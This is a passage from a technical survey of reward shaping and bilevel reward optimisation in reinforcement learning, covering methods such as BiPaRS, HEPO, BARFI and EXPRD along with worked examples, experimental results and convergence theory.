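Extra training does not explain the large gains. With 4,500 episodes and no extra reward, agents solved DoorKey-8×8 only 4.7% of the time and KeyCorridor 12.9%. Much of the benefit seems to come from a general list of common mistakes, which was in the repair prompts but not in the first-attempt prompt. With that list and the training numbers but no specific warnings, agents solved DoorKey-8×8 87.6% of the time and KeyCorridor 70.7%. With only the training numbers, the rates were 68.6% and 11.5%.

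In a stricter test, the language models had this advice and a full description of the environment from the start. Repair then raised KeyCorridor success from 84.2% to 99.9% with Claude Opus 5, but lowered it from 52.1% to 46.5% with Haiku. DeepSeek V4 Pro's first attempts already reached 99.5% on DoorKey-8×8. Across three models and two puzzles, none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction.

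Wang and colleagues also compared repair with a small search that gave Haiku no diagnostic warnings. Haiku wrote two rewards and revised the better one twice, and the search kept the best of the four. With the same number of language-model calls and the same limit on training episodes, the search reached 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for repair. Neither difference was significant, so there is no good evidence that repairing rewards using diagnostic warnings works better than selecting them by score.

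The diagnostics can also make a reward worse. Hopper and HalfCheetah have no success event, so the system always recorded a success rate of 0. High returns with no recorded success triggered the flooding warning every time, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. On Hopper, agents reached an average return of 525 with the repaired reward and 882 with the ordinary reward, in the same total number of episodes.

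The success rate after 500 episodes partly measures speed, while the success rates in the table measure final performance. Wang and colleagues also measured speed directly, by counting the episodes an agent needed to reach 80% success. On two DoorKey puzzles, agents needed fewer episodes with the repaired reward than with the hand-written one, not counting the episodes spent on repair.

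## How can an agent learn where to trust a designer's hints?

A hint from a person or a language model is often only partly right. It may reward the correct behaviour by the wrong amount, or help in some states and mislead in others. A designer can keep the hint as it is and let the outer level learn how strongly to apply it.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, give the example of the shooting game Doom. A designer may know that picking up objects is good and losing health is bad, but not how large a reward each event should carry. Their method is called BiPaRS, short for bilevel optimization of parameterized reward shaping. It takes a shaping reward f as given and trains the agent on

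r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + z_φ(s, a) f(s, a).

The shaping weight z_φ is a neural network with parameters φ that outputs a number for each state and action. A weight of 1 applies the hint as written, 0 removes it, and a negative weight reverses it. The outer level cannot add advice where the hint f is 0, because any weight times 0 is 0.

### The gradient and three approximations

The bilevel problem is the usual one, with r + z_φ f as the training reward: choose φ so that the fully trained policy earns the most task reward. Hu and colleagues prove that the gradient of the task return J is

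∇_φ J = E[ ∇_φ log π_θ(a | s) Q(s, a) ],

where Q is the policy's action value under the task reward. This is the ordinary policy gradient with φ in place of θ. It favours changes to the weights that make valuable actions more likely. The proof assumes bounded rewards and a policy that varies smoothly with φ.

The theorem doesn't give a way to compute ∇_φ log π_θ. The policy's formula contains θ but not φ, and φ affects θ only through training, so computing the gradient exactly would require knowing how the fully trained policy changes when φ changes slightly. Hu and colleagues approximate the gradient in three ways.

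*Explicit mapping* gives the policy the current weights z_φ(s) as an extra input. The chain rule then has two factors that are easy to compute: how the policy's output changes with that input, and how the input changes with φ. The amount of computation grows only with m, the number of parameters in the weight network. The method assumes that the policy's immediate response to different weights resembles what it would learn by training under them. It also misses how the weights in one state affect what the agent learns to do in others. In the corridor, a larger reward for going right in cell 3 eventually teaches the agent to go right in cell 2, but the policy's input in cell 2 includes only cell 2's weights.

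The *one-step meta-gradient* is LIRPG's gradient with the weighted hint z_φ f in place of the intrinsic reward. When hints follow a useful action, the outer level raises the weights on positive hints and lowers the weights on negative ones.

If the policy has n parameters and φ has m, the full derivative of the updated policy with respect to φ is a table of n × m numbers. With 5,000 policy parameters and 300 weight parameters, the table would have 1.5 million entries. Hu and colleagues avoid building it by multiplying the factors in a different order, so the computation per sample grows with n + m, here 5,300.

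The *incremental meta-gradient* also counts the effect of φ on earlier updates. It keeps a running derivative h = ∇_φ θ and revises it after each update:

h ← [ I + α Σ Q̃ ∇²_θ log π_θ ] h + α Σ ∇_θ log π_θ ∇_φ Q̃,

where I is the identity matrix, α is the policy's step size and Q̃ is the action value under the training reward. The two-armed bandit shows the difference. With a step size of 1 and no bonus, the one-step derivative at the second update is 0.246, while the incremental derivative is 0.488, because a bonus would have moved the policy in both updates. However, the outer level can only change φ from now on, so it isn't obvious that the longer derivative gives a better direction.

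The second derivatives in this method take a lot of computation, on the order of n³ per sample according to Hu and colleagues, who suggest approximating the term or leaving it out. In the bandit, leaving it out changes 0.488 to 0.496. On Humanoid, their largest task, they left it out and also used a smaller policy network. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids second derivatives by design and lists reward shaping among its applications.

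All three versions use the same loop. The agent collects experience and updates its policy on r̃. The updated policy then collects a fresh batch, and the outer level uses the task rewards in that batch to adjust φ. The fresh batch avoids the correlated noise that Xu and colleagues criticized in LIRPG, but it requires more experience.

The loop doesn't quite solve the stated problem, in which the policy is evaluated at the end of training. BiPaRS evaluates the policy after each round of updates, so it favours weights that help in the short term. A later method, BARFI, instead differentiates the condition that learning has converged.

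### Helpful, harmful and random hints

Hu and colleagues first tested BiPaRS on cartpole, with PPO as the learner. The task reward was −1 if the pole fell and 0 otherwise, and an episode lasted at most 200 steps. The helpful hint gave a reward of 0.1 whenever the agent pushed the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. They ran each method 20 times for 1.2 million steps per run, and the weights started at 1.

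They then tried a harmful hint, which subtracted 0.1 from the agent's reward whenever the pole's angle got smaller. An agent that balances the pole for 200 steps and reduces the angle on half of them loses 10, while the penalty for letting the pole fall is only 1. In another test, the hints were random numbers between −1 and 1. The table shows roughly how many steps the agents kept the pole up.

| Hint | Agent chooses any force | Agent chooses between two forces |
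| --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain PPO) | 180 | 170 |
| Helpful, with BiPaRS | slightly better than plain PPO | close to 200 |
| Harmful, with BiPaRS | 130 with explicit mapping, 180 with the meta-gradients | above 170 with the meta-gradients |
| Random, with BiPaRS | 170 with explicit mapping | 150 |

With the helpful hint, an agent that added it at full strength also came close to 200, so this test shows only that learning the weights did not hurt performance. In the version where the agent could choose any force, the average weight rose from 1 to 1.5 with the one-step meta-gradient and to 1.8 with the incremental one.

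Agents that applied the harmful hint at full strength did badly throughout training. BiPaRS learned negative weights for it, which reversed its sign and made it helpful. A random hint can't be fixed this way, and the best response is to ignore it. With the random hint, BiPaRS did better than the other shaping methods but somewhat worse than plain PPO with no hint.

Hu and colleagues set the outer learning rate 50 times higher for the harmful and random hints than for the helpful one, so that the weights would move away from 1 quickly. A designer who doesn't know whether a hint is good could not choose the rate this way. The experiments show that BiPaRS can correct a bad hint, but not that one setting works for both good and bad hints.

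The researchers also reused the weights from the harmful-hint test to train new policies. These agents learned much faster than agents that also had to learn the weights, and their final policies were better than plain PPO's. The comparison doesn't include the run that produced the weights.

Dynamic potential-based advice, a rival method, converts any hint into a potential as the agent learns. Its inventors claimed policy invariance, but Bahrpeyma reports that later work showed it can change the optimal policy. In the harmful-hint test, the method did as badly as using the hint directly.

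### A hint that conflicts with the task

The next experiments used five simulated bodies in MuJoCo: Swimmer, Hopper, Humanoid, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The hint was

f(s, a) = w (0.25 − average torque),

where w, between 10 and 100, brought the hint to the scale of the task reward. It rewards gentle movements, which usually conflict with moving well. The weights started at 1 and had to stay between −1 and 1. Each method had ten runs of 3.2 million steps, or 4.8 million on Walker2d.

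On Hopper, both meta-gradient versions scored far higher than the methods that used the hint in full, and explicit mapping also beat those methods. The agents' torque fell at first and then rose again, as would be expected if the outer level took time to learn that low torque hurt performance. BiPaRS also raised torque on Walker2d, but on Swimmer and HalfCheetah it only slowed the decline. Hu and colleagues note that the hint made these tasks harder, so their scores may be below the best published ones. The test shows that being able to reject a hint is valuable, but not that the hint was worth having.

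The torque term came from safety research, where it served as a constraint. If a designer wants gentle movements, an outer level that removes the term makes the agent worse. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) notes that methods like BiPaRS change the shaping terms while keeping the true reward fixed. Any term the designer values for its own sake therefore belongs in the task reward, because the outer level will give up everything else to increase task return.

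### One weight or many?

Each cartpole hint was either helpful in every state or harmful in every state, and the weights BiPaRS learned for them hardly varied between states. Hu and colleagues therefore tried a much simpler method, which learns a single weight for the whole hint. In the version of cartpole where the agent can choose any force, this method learned better and faster than all the others with either hint.

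This control weakens the earlier results as evidence for BiPaRS's main idea. They show that adjusting a hint's strength can help, but using a network to set a separate weight for every state and action made learning slower. A likely reason is that all the agent's experience helps tune a single weight, whereas a network also has to learn that its weights should be the same everywhere.

Hu and colleagues then built a hint that was good in half the states. An action that reduced the pole's angle received a reward of 0.1 when the pole leaned right and −0.1 when it leaned left. The table shows what the agent receives for a correct action under different weights.

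| Weight | Pole leans right | Pole leans left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 everywhere | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| −1 everywhere | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 everywhere | 0 | 0 |
| 1 when leaning right, −1 when leaning left | 0.1 | 0.1 |

No single weight can make this hint helpful on both sides. BiPaRS did best here, and the single-weight method did worse than it had with the uniform hints. Across 100 states, the weights from explicit mapping varied considerably with the cart's position and the pole's angle.

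State-dependent weights are worth learning when a hint's quality depends on the state. For example, straight-line distance to a goal is a good guide in an open room but a bad one behind a wall. When there is no reason to expect such variation, these experiments favour a single weight. However, the evidence for state-dependent weights comes from one artificial hint in one small task.

### Weighting several rewards

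A designer who has several hints can learn one weight for each. Fu, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Successive Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Auxiliary Rewards*, choose new weights at every policy update. Their method, ASR, first computes a separate gradient for each reward. It then looks for the combination that promises the largest improvement from one update. For a vector of weights w, the predicted improvement is proportional to

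√( wᵀ Gᵀ H⁻¹ G w ),

where the columns of G are the separate gradients and H measures how strongly each change of parameters alters the policy. With n rewards, this requires only an n × n table, so it is cheap to solve. One version of ASR concentrates the weight on few rewards, another spreads it more evenly, and a third maximizes the size of the parameter change.

The predicted improvement is in the weighted reward, not in task return, so a hint with larger numbers tends to get more weight whether or not it helps. In the corridor, ASR would at first favor the backwards potential over the plain task reward, because the task reward gives no gradient until the agent reaches the exit. BiPaRS could in principle detect this mistake once the agent had received some task reward.

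Fu and colleagues use potential-based hints to preserve the optimal policy, since any fixed weighted sum of them is also potential-based. Changing the weights can break this guarantee. Bahrpeyma explains that if the weight on a potential changes from w to w′ between steps, the shaping reward must be γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s) for the terms to cancel. Multiplying γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) by w breaks the cancellation. ASR largely avoids this problem because it changes weights only between updates. BiPaRS's weights generally break the cancellation even if they stay fixed over time, because they differ between neighbouring states.

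The tests covered MountainCar, CartPole, Acrobot and two video games, Freeway and Catcher. On MountainCar, the hints were potentials based on the car's height, speed and position. ASR learned faster than a fixed combination of the same hints and gave the original reward a below-average weight. However, Fu and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds and plotted only the best two runs, so the results show how fast the methods can learn in good runs but not how reliable they are.

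### Learned weights since 2025

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, return to a single weight. Their algorithm, HEPO, trains one policy only on the hint h and another on (1 + α)r + h. It adjusts α by comparing the two policies' task returns:

α ← α − η [ J(mixed policy) − J(hint-only policy) ], with α never below 0.

If the mixed policy does worse at the task than the hint-only policy, α rises and the task reward gets more weight. The hint's weight relative to the task reward is 1/(1 + α), so HEPO can weaken a hint but not reverse it. Each policy collects half the data and both learn from all of it, so HEPO needs no more experience than ordinary PPO.

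On 29 simulated robot tasks with expert-written hints, HEPO had a 62% chance of beating a policy trained on the hint alone. Lee and colleagues also asked twelve graduate students to write rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Some students weighted the terms poorly, and two of the rewards had the wrong sign on distance, so they rewarded the arm for moving away. HEPO did significantly better than PPO on 9 of the 12 rewards. On a scale where 1 is PPO's score with the expert reward, the typical score was 0.94 for HEPO and 0.44 for PPO. Using the students' hints as potentials gave a typical score of 0.

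HEPO is not guaranteed to reach the optimal policy, and its constraint offers little protection against a terrible hint. If the hint-only policy never succeeds, the mixed policy can't do worse, so the constraint doesn't raise α.

*Reward Training Wheels* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second reinforcement learning agent as a teacher. The teacher sets a weight between 0 and 1 for each of three or four auxiliary rewards, based on the robot's recent performance, and receives the robot's task reward as its own. The table shows success rates in simulation.

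| Task | Expert's fixed weights | Random changing weights | Teacher's weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation in narrow spaces | 80.3% | 76.2% | 82.7% |
| Off-road driving | 34.4% | 12.2% | 76.7% |

The navigation gain is about the size of the variation between runs, but the off-road gain is large. The poor results with random weights show that changing the weights isn't enough by itself. However, the off-road expert may have chosen badly, and a better fixed set of weights might do as well as the teacher. *InterReal* (2026) uses a similar outer agent for robots that handle objects. That agent chooses reward weights using tracking errors and trains only once every several rounds of the robot's learning, which keeps the extra computation small.

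Other recent methods adjust weights by a rule, without measuring the effect on a separate task reward. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a language model to judge answers, gives more weight to reward terms far from their target scores. It reports better results than with fixed weights. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) favours objectives whose gradients are large and agree with those of the other objectives. *LaGEA* (2025) applies hints from a vision-language model only when a robot is failing, and reduces them as the robot improves.

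Changing the weights of a reward function's terms cannot make up for a missing term. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested this on racing rewards written by a language model. The researchers adjusted the weights of existing reward functions to match the best reward function found. This improved performance in one case but was not enough in another.

In other tasks, the exact weights hardly matter. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) trained simulated arms to press the correct button. When the reward had no penalty for effort, any success bonus between 0.5 and 100 led to 100% accuracy, though training was slower with larger bonuses. When the reward included an effort penalty, the designer had to balance that penalty against the reward for getting closer to the button.

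## What changes when the outer level judges the finished policy?

LIRPG evaluates a training reward by the policy after one update, and BiPaRS evaluates it after each short round of updates. An outer level that evaluates only the policy at the end of training may select a very different reward.

Suppose an agent starts at a fork. Going left ends the episode with a task reward of 0.5. Going right leads to two more choices, and the agent gets 1 if it makes both correctly and 0 otherwise. At first the agent picks every action by coin flip, so going right is worth 0.25 on average and the agent's expected return is 0.375. The designer can add a bonus of 0.6 to one direction at the fork. The table shows the task return after one exact policy-gradient step of size 1 and at the end of training.

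| Bonus at the fork | Task return after one update | Task return after full training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.387 | 1 |
| 0.6 for going left | 0.395 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 for going right | 0.378 | 1 |

The bonus for going left looks best after one update, but the agent ends up with a task return of only 0.5, because the bonus makes going left worth 1.1 in training reward, more than the agent can ever get by going right. With no bonus, the agent shifts toward going left for about 15 updates, until it makes each later choice correctly about 71% of the time and going right has an expected return above 0.5. With the bonus for going right, going right is the better choice from the start.

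### Short-horizon bias

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) named this problem short-horizon bias in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. They studied learning rates, not rewards. Their main example was gradient descent with noisy gradients on a quadratic loss in 1,000 dimensions, some steep and others nearly flat. Small steps reduce the jitter in the steep directions, which lowers the loss immediately. Progress in the flat directions requires large steps for a long time.

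A schedule that always minimized the loss after the next step had a final loss of 63.86, worse than the 42.19 reached by the best fixed setting. A schedule tuned for the loss after 250 steps had a final loss of 4.25.

In this model the bias requires both noise and uneven curvature. Without noise, the two schedules were the same. In reinforcement learning, removing noise is not enough to remove the bias. The gradients in the fork were exact, and the one-update judgement was still wrong.

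Tuning over a somewhat longer horizon wasn't enough either. When a small network learned to recognize handwritten digits, its training loss after 20,000 steps was more than 1,000 times as high with a learning-rate schedule tuned for 100 steps as with one tuned for all 20,000. The difference in classification errors was less drastic.

A learned reward can have the same problem, since scaling a reward can act like changing the learning rate. The direction of the bias may vary, though. In the two-armed bandit, where payoffs were certain, the one-update objective favoured ever larger steps, while in the noisy quadratic it favoured steps that were too small. The experiments of Wu and colleagues don't show how large the bias is for rewards.

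### Three ways to look further ahead

The most direct remedy is to *unroll* more updates, which means differentiating through each of them. Zheng and colleagues unrolled five. Unrolling 1,000 normally requires storing the intermediate results of all 1,000, so memory limits how many updates one can unroll.

An *implicit gradient* uses only the end point of learning, regardless of the path the learner took. Once learning has converged, no small change to the policy improves its training return. If the designer then makes a small change to the reward, the policy has to move slightly to satisfy that condition again. The size and direction of this move give the derivative used at the outer level. The method assumes that learning has converged and involves second derivatives of the training return.

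A *penalty method* adjusts the reward and the policy together. It maximizes task return minus a penalty that grows the further the policy falls short of the best policy for the current training reward. This avoids second derivatives, but computing the penalty requires a nearly optimal policy for each reward tried during the search.

None of the three solves the problem from the corridor example, where evaluating only the finished policy could not distinguish a good potential from a backwards one. An outer objective for speed has to measure more than the finished policy.

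### BARFI's blended reward and discount penalty

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, add a penalty on the learner's discount factor. Their method, BARFI, starts with a task reward r and a designer's shaping reward f, and trains the agent on the blend

r_φ(s, a) = φ₁(s) + φ₂(s) r(s, a) + φ₃(s) f(s, a).

Because the three functions of the state have adjustable parameters, BARFI can reweight the task reward and the hint in each state and add a reward of its own where both are zero. BiPaRS could only reweight the hint.

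BARFI also learns the discount factor γ_in that the learner uses in training. The outer objective is

J(θ(φ, γ_in)) − λγ_in,

where θ(φ, γ_in) is the policy at the end of learning, J is its task return and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A learner with a low discount factor gives little weight to later rewards. It can do well at the task only if the rewards that come soon after an action show whether the action was good.

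Gupta and colleagues argue that rewarding density alone would not achieve this. A reward of −1 in every state except the goal is dense, but it gives the agent no information about how to reach the goal.

In the three-cell corridor, the penalty can distinguish between two potentials that lead to the same final policy when γ_in is 0.9. The rewards are those from the earlier table, and only γ_in varies. When the potential is the optimal values, an agent goes right in every cell even with γ_in = 0. With the backwards potential, a fully trained agent stays in cell 1 unless γ_in is above about 0.56. The penalty therefore favours the good potential.

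The penalty separates the good potential from the plain task reward less strongly. A perfect learner can find the exit with the task reward even when γ_in is 0.01, because going right from cell 1 is worth 0.0001 and going left first is worth 0.000001. For a real learner, noise or regularization would usually hide such a small difference. So how strongly the penalty favours prompt feedback depends on how imperfect the learner is.

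Gupta and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough reward can correct some errors in the learning algorithm. Many policy-gradient methods leave out a factor of γᵗ that belongs in the exact gradient. With γ_in = 0, there is a reward that makes the update without this factor equal the exact gradient. However, that reward contains the current policy's action values, so it would have to change whenever the policy does, and the theorem doesn't show that BARFI finds this reward.

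### A gradient from the end of learning

Let Δ(θ, φ) be the learner's expected policy update. At convergence, Δ(θ, φ) = 0. If φ changes slightly, θ must change so that Δ stays at 0, which gives

∂Δ/∂φ + H · dθ/dφ = 0, where H = ∂Δ/∂θ.

Solving for dθ/dφ and applying the chain rule gives the implicit gradient:

dJ/dφ = −∇_θ J · H⁻¹ · ∂Δ/∂φ.

In the earlier two-armed bandit with a bonus φ on the good arm, suppose the learner maximizes σ(θ)(1 + φ) − 0.05θ², where the last term stops θ from growing forever. With no bonus, learning ends at θ ≈ 1.50, where H is about −0.195 and ∂Δ/∂φ is about 0.150. So dθ/dφ is about 0.77, and the chance of pulling the good arm rises at a rate of about 0.115 per unit of bonus.

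Without the last term, θ has no finite end point and the formula doesn't apply. More generally, a small change in the reward often doesn't change the optimal policy, so the outer gradient is 0. H may also have no inverse. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend regularizing the policy, either by penalizing large parameters or by rewarding randomness, so that the policy responds smoothly to the reward.

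For a policy with 10,000 parameters, H has 100 million entries, and inverting it directly would take on the order of a trillion operations. BARFI uses a Neumann series instead. For a number a between 0 and 1,

1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …

The same holds for a matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1:

H⁻¹ = η [ I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + … ],

where the small number η scales H into that range (after a change of sign if its eigenvalues are negative). BARFI never builds H. It starts with the vector ∇_θ J and repeatedly multiplies it by I − ηH, which automatic differentiation can do without the full matrix. Time and memory then grow only in proportion to the number of parameters.

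Cutting off the series can change the gradient a lot. In the bandit, the true inverse of 0.195 is 5.13, but with η = 1 the first six terms sum to only 3.73. The BARFI experiments also used six terms, with η at 0.0005 or 0.001. With η = 0.0005, the sum is about 6η for small eigenvalues and within about 12% of that for an eigenvalue of 100. In directions with eigenvalues in this range, BARFI hardly uses the curvature, and its gradient resembles a one-update meta-gradient taken at the trained policy. How much this matters depends on how large the eigenvalues of H are.

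BARFI's outer level judges the policy before it has finished learning. After each change of reward, BARFI makes 15 policy updates on stored experience, starting from the previous policy. Gupta and colleagues expect this to be enough because a small change of reward should only slightly change the policy that learning converges to. They also cite earlier theory that bounds the error when learning stops near that policy.

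### BARFI with good and bad hints

The main tests used CartPole, where the maximum score is 500, and a version of MountainCar where the agent gets a reward of 1 only for reaching the top of a hill. For CartPole, the researchers first tuned a controller that solves the task. The good hint gave 5 when the agent's action matched the controller's and −1 when it didn't, and the bad hint reversed both signs. For MountainCar, one hint rewarded pushing in the direction the car was already moving, a strategy known to work. The other rewarded speed, which is only loosely related to success.

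| How the learner uses the hint | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, bad hint | MountainCar, push with the motion | MountainCar, speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Adds it to the task reward | 498.9 | 9.04 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Uses it as a potential | 8.98 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI came close to the best score in every column. Plain addition did slightly better with the good CartPole hint, but it failed completely with the bad one. These scores measure task performance, so they show that BARFI is robust to bad hints, not that it learns faster.

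The comparison doesn't include a learner that uses only the task reward. In CartPole, that learner might have done as well as BARFI with the bad hint, since the best response to a bad hint can be to ignore it. The table also doesn't include a one-update method such as LIRPG or BiPaRS, so it doesn't show that judging a later policy produces a better reward. Gupta and colleagues tuned the settings of each method, and BARFI has many more settings than the learner it builds on.

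Two grid tests show what BARFI learns. In one, the agent received 100 for reaching the goal and a hint reward of 50 for entering the centre. When the two rewards were simply added, the agent circled around the centre. BARFI learned weights that penalized entering the centre, and the agent reached the goal. In the other test, the hint led the agent back towards the start in one part of the grid and towards the goal in the rest. BARFI reversed the hint only where it led back towards the start. This result adds to the evidence for state-dependent weights, although the hint was again artificial.

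On HalfCheetah, the task reward was forward movement and the hint was a penalty for using torque. All methods learned with the usual penalty. With a penalty four times as large, the baselines that added it at full strength failed, while BARFI and a version that unrolled every inner update both learned. In this experiment, BARFI adjusted only a constant reward and the weight on the penalty, and the discount factor stayed fixed, so the result supports learning a weight but doesn't test the discount penalty.

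The unrolled version of BARFI needed more computation and memory as the number of inner updates grew. The implicit version avoided this growth because it uses only the last policy. In these experiments, the implicit gradient's clearest advantage is lower memory use rather than better performance.

### Does a potential speed up policy gradients?

Gupta and colleagues also make a general argument against potential-based shaping. The shaping terms telescope here too, so if the potential is 0 where the episode ends, shaping changes the return from time t onward only by −Φ(s_t), which doesn't depend on the action a_t. A policy gradient multiplies the return by ∇ log π(a_t | s_t), which averages to 0 over the policy's actions because their probabilities always add up to 1. So shaping doesn't change the expected policy gradient.

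It does affect the noise. Subtracting a number that depends only on the state is a standard way to reduce the variance of a policy gradient, and a potential works in the same way. In the two-armed bandit at θ = 0, with rewards of 1 and 0, the average gradient is 0.25 whatever the potential. The variance of a one-pull estimate is

| Potential | Variance |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (no shaping) | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 (the value of the current policy) | 0 |
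| 1 (the optimal value) | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.5625 |

The best potential here is the value of the agent's current policy. The optimal value, which was ideal for the Q-learner in the corridor, works no better than no shaping, and an overestimate makes learning noisier. Many policy-gradient methods already subtract an estimate of the current policy's value, so adding a potential may help little.

This proof covers learners that use complete returns. It doesn't cover learners that update one estimate from the next, as Q-learning does, and Zou and colleagues found their speed-ups with value-based learners such as DQN. The proof also requires the potential to be the same at the end of every episode. If a time limit stops the agent in an ordinary state and the learner keeps that state's potential, the expected gradient can change.

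The experiments are weaker evidence than the proof. Three of the four hints in the main table depend on the agent's action, but the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell covers only potentials that depend on the state. For action-dependent hints, the baseline trained on

r(s, a) + γf(s′, a′) − f(s, a).

The terms still telescope, but they now leave −f(s_t, a_t) in the return from time t, so the learner follows the hint with its sign reversed. In CartPole, the good hint effectively took away 5 for each correct action and gave 1 for each wrong one. This explains why the baseline scored 8.98 with the good hint and a perfect 500 with the bad one, nearly the reverse of the results from plain addition. These scores come from a misuse of shaping and don't show that shaping by state fails.

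The speed hint in MountainCar depends only on the state, so the theorem does apply there. The baseline still scored 0.00, which fits the proof because shaping should give the same average update as the sparse task reward alone. The score also suggests that the agent would have learned little from the task reward alone, which makes BARFI's 0.90 more impressive. But speed is a poor potential for this task, and a better one might have reduced the noise enough to help.

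### What the theory guarantees

BARFI assumes that learning converges and that H has an inverse. Other researchers try to prove when the outer search converges. Their guarantees concern *stationary points*, where small changes to the reward no longer improve the outer objective, but the reward at such a point can be far from the best one.

*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) analyses the same kind of implicit gradient. Its main application is learning a reward from people's preferences between pairs of behaviours. The policy trained on the reward produces those behaviours, so changing the reward also changes the outer level's data. Earlier methods ignored this effect. *PARL* proves convergence at a rate of 1/T, where T is the number of outer-loop rounds, provided that the inner problem has a unique solution. In simulated robot tasks, its method required up to 63% fewer samples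 than the methods it was compared with. The gain came from a more accurate outer objective, so it isn't evidence about rewards designed for speed.

*Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* argues that the implicit gradient isn't well defined in general, because the inner return is not convex. Its own method maximizes

J(θ) − λ [ max J_φ(θ′) − J_φ(θ) ],

where J_φ is the return under the training reward, the maximum runs over all policies θ′, and λ is now the weight of the penalty. The bracket is 0 when the policy is optimal for its training reward. For the reward's parameters, the gradient is λ times

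E[ Σ γᵗ ∇r_φ(s_t, a_t) ] under the current policy − the same sum under the best policy for r_φ.

The update, which uses no second derivatives, raises the reward for what the current policy does and lowers it for what the best policy under the training reward does. The current policy is also learning to do the task, so the reward gradually comes to favour behaviour that earns task reward.

To bring the policy within δ of optimal for its training reward, λ must be on the order of 1/δ, and a larger λ requires smaller steps. A second penalty, based on the optimal action values in each state, reduces the required λ to the order of 1/√δ. The convergence theorem assumes a finite number of states, smooth rewards, a regularized inner problem and an accurate enough inner solver. It also assumes that every policy can eventually reach every state. The paper lists reward shaping as an application, but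 its experiments cover games between a leader and a follower, learning from preferences, and incentive design.

*Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* finds another way around the inverse of H. With a bonus of weight τ for randomness, the optimal policy satisfies

log π∗(a | s) = [ Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s) ] / τ.

Differentiating with respect to the reward's parameters gives

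∇_φ log π∗(a | s) = [ ∇_φ Q∗(s, a) − ∇_φ V∗(s) ] / τ.

Both terms on the right are expected discounted sums of ∇r_φ under the optimal policy, and they always exist when γ is below 1. A change of reward therefore makes an action more likely if it raises the rewards that follow that action by more than the average for the state. For regularized problems with finitely many states, this formula gives the term that BiPaRS had to approximate. The regularization matters because of the factor 1/τ, which makes the policy react more abruptly to a change in the best action as τ shrinks.

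These results concern the regularized problem, whose best policy may differ from the original problem's. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* gradually reduces the regularization during the search, and updates the reward, policies and value estimates in a single loop. Its theorem guarantees convergence to a stationary point of the original problem, but the guaranteed rate is very slow. The squared outer gradient falls as k^(−1/10) after k steps, so making it ten times smaller could take ten billion times as many steps. With fixed regularization, the rate is k^(−1/3), and the same reduction requires 1,000 times as many steps.

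The theorem also assumes that the matrix of second derivatives of the return always has an inverse, even though the algorithm never computes it. Taken literally, this assumption fails for the policies in the proof, which have one number per state and action. Adding the same amount to every number for a state leaves the policy unchanged, so the return is flat in that direction. Fixing one number per state removes this problem, but in the unregularized bandit the second derivative is still 0 when the two arms are equally likely.

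In the paper's first experiment, the outer level chose where to put a goal on a 10 by 10 grid, and gradually reducing the regularization gave better results than holding it at either of two fixed amounts. In the second, small four-layer language models learned to write positive tweets, with a rule-based sentiment score standing in for human preferences. The algorithm did better than a standard procedure that trains the reward model first and then freezes it, and better than a version that alternated between the two levels but ignored how the reward changes the policy. The convergence theorem doesn't cover the language model runs because they used neural networks and no regularization.

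None of these theorems bounds how quickly an agent learns from the reward the search finds. In the unregularized shaping problem, a search that starts from the task reward can stop immediately, because an agent fully trained on that reward already gets the highest possible task return.

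## Can a sparse reward that people can read still teach quickly?

To find a reward that teaches quickly, an outer level can maximize an informativeness score instead of training agents. Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021) do this in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, and they also want people to be able to read the reward. Their method, EXPRD, looks for the most informative reward that is non-zero in only a few states.

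They give three reasons for wanting a sparse, readable reward. The learner may be a person, for example in an educational game or a medical simulator, who needs to see what the points are for. Robot engineers often describe a long task by its subgoals or by logical conditions, which put rewards in only a few places. A reward with few entries is also easier to check for changes an attacker may have made to steer the agent towards another policy.

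### Why fast rewards tend to be dense

Shaping with V∗ teaches quickly because it immediately penalizes each wrong action by the full return that action loses in the long run, as in the corridor. But a person reading this reward has to go through a number for nearly every state and action.

Sparsity conflicts with fast learning in states without a reward. There, all actions look equal to an agent that considers only its next reward, so every state where the choice matters would need its own reward. An agent that considers the next few rewards can also use one several steps away, so a single reward can guide it in several states. This makes a compromise between sparsity and speed possible.

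### Scoring a reward at several horizons

Let π be an optimal policy for the task, and let Q_h(s, a) be the expected discounted reward from step 0 to step h if the agent takes a in s and then follows π. The *h-step optimality gap* of action a is

δ_h(s, a) = Q_h(s, π(s)) − Q_h(s, a).

At h = 0 this compares only immediate rewards, and as h grows it approaches the difference in long-run value. With δ∗(s, a) for the long-run gap under the task reward, the score of a training reward R is

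I(R) = − Σ max(0, δ∗(s, a) − δ_h(s, a)),

where the sum runs over a chosen set of horizons, all states, and all actions that are not optimal for the task. The function max(0, ·), a hinge loss, gives no credit for a gap that is larger than necessary.

Shaping with V∗ gets the maximum score of 0 at every horizon, because π then earns 0 at every step and the later rewards don't change the gap.

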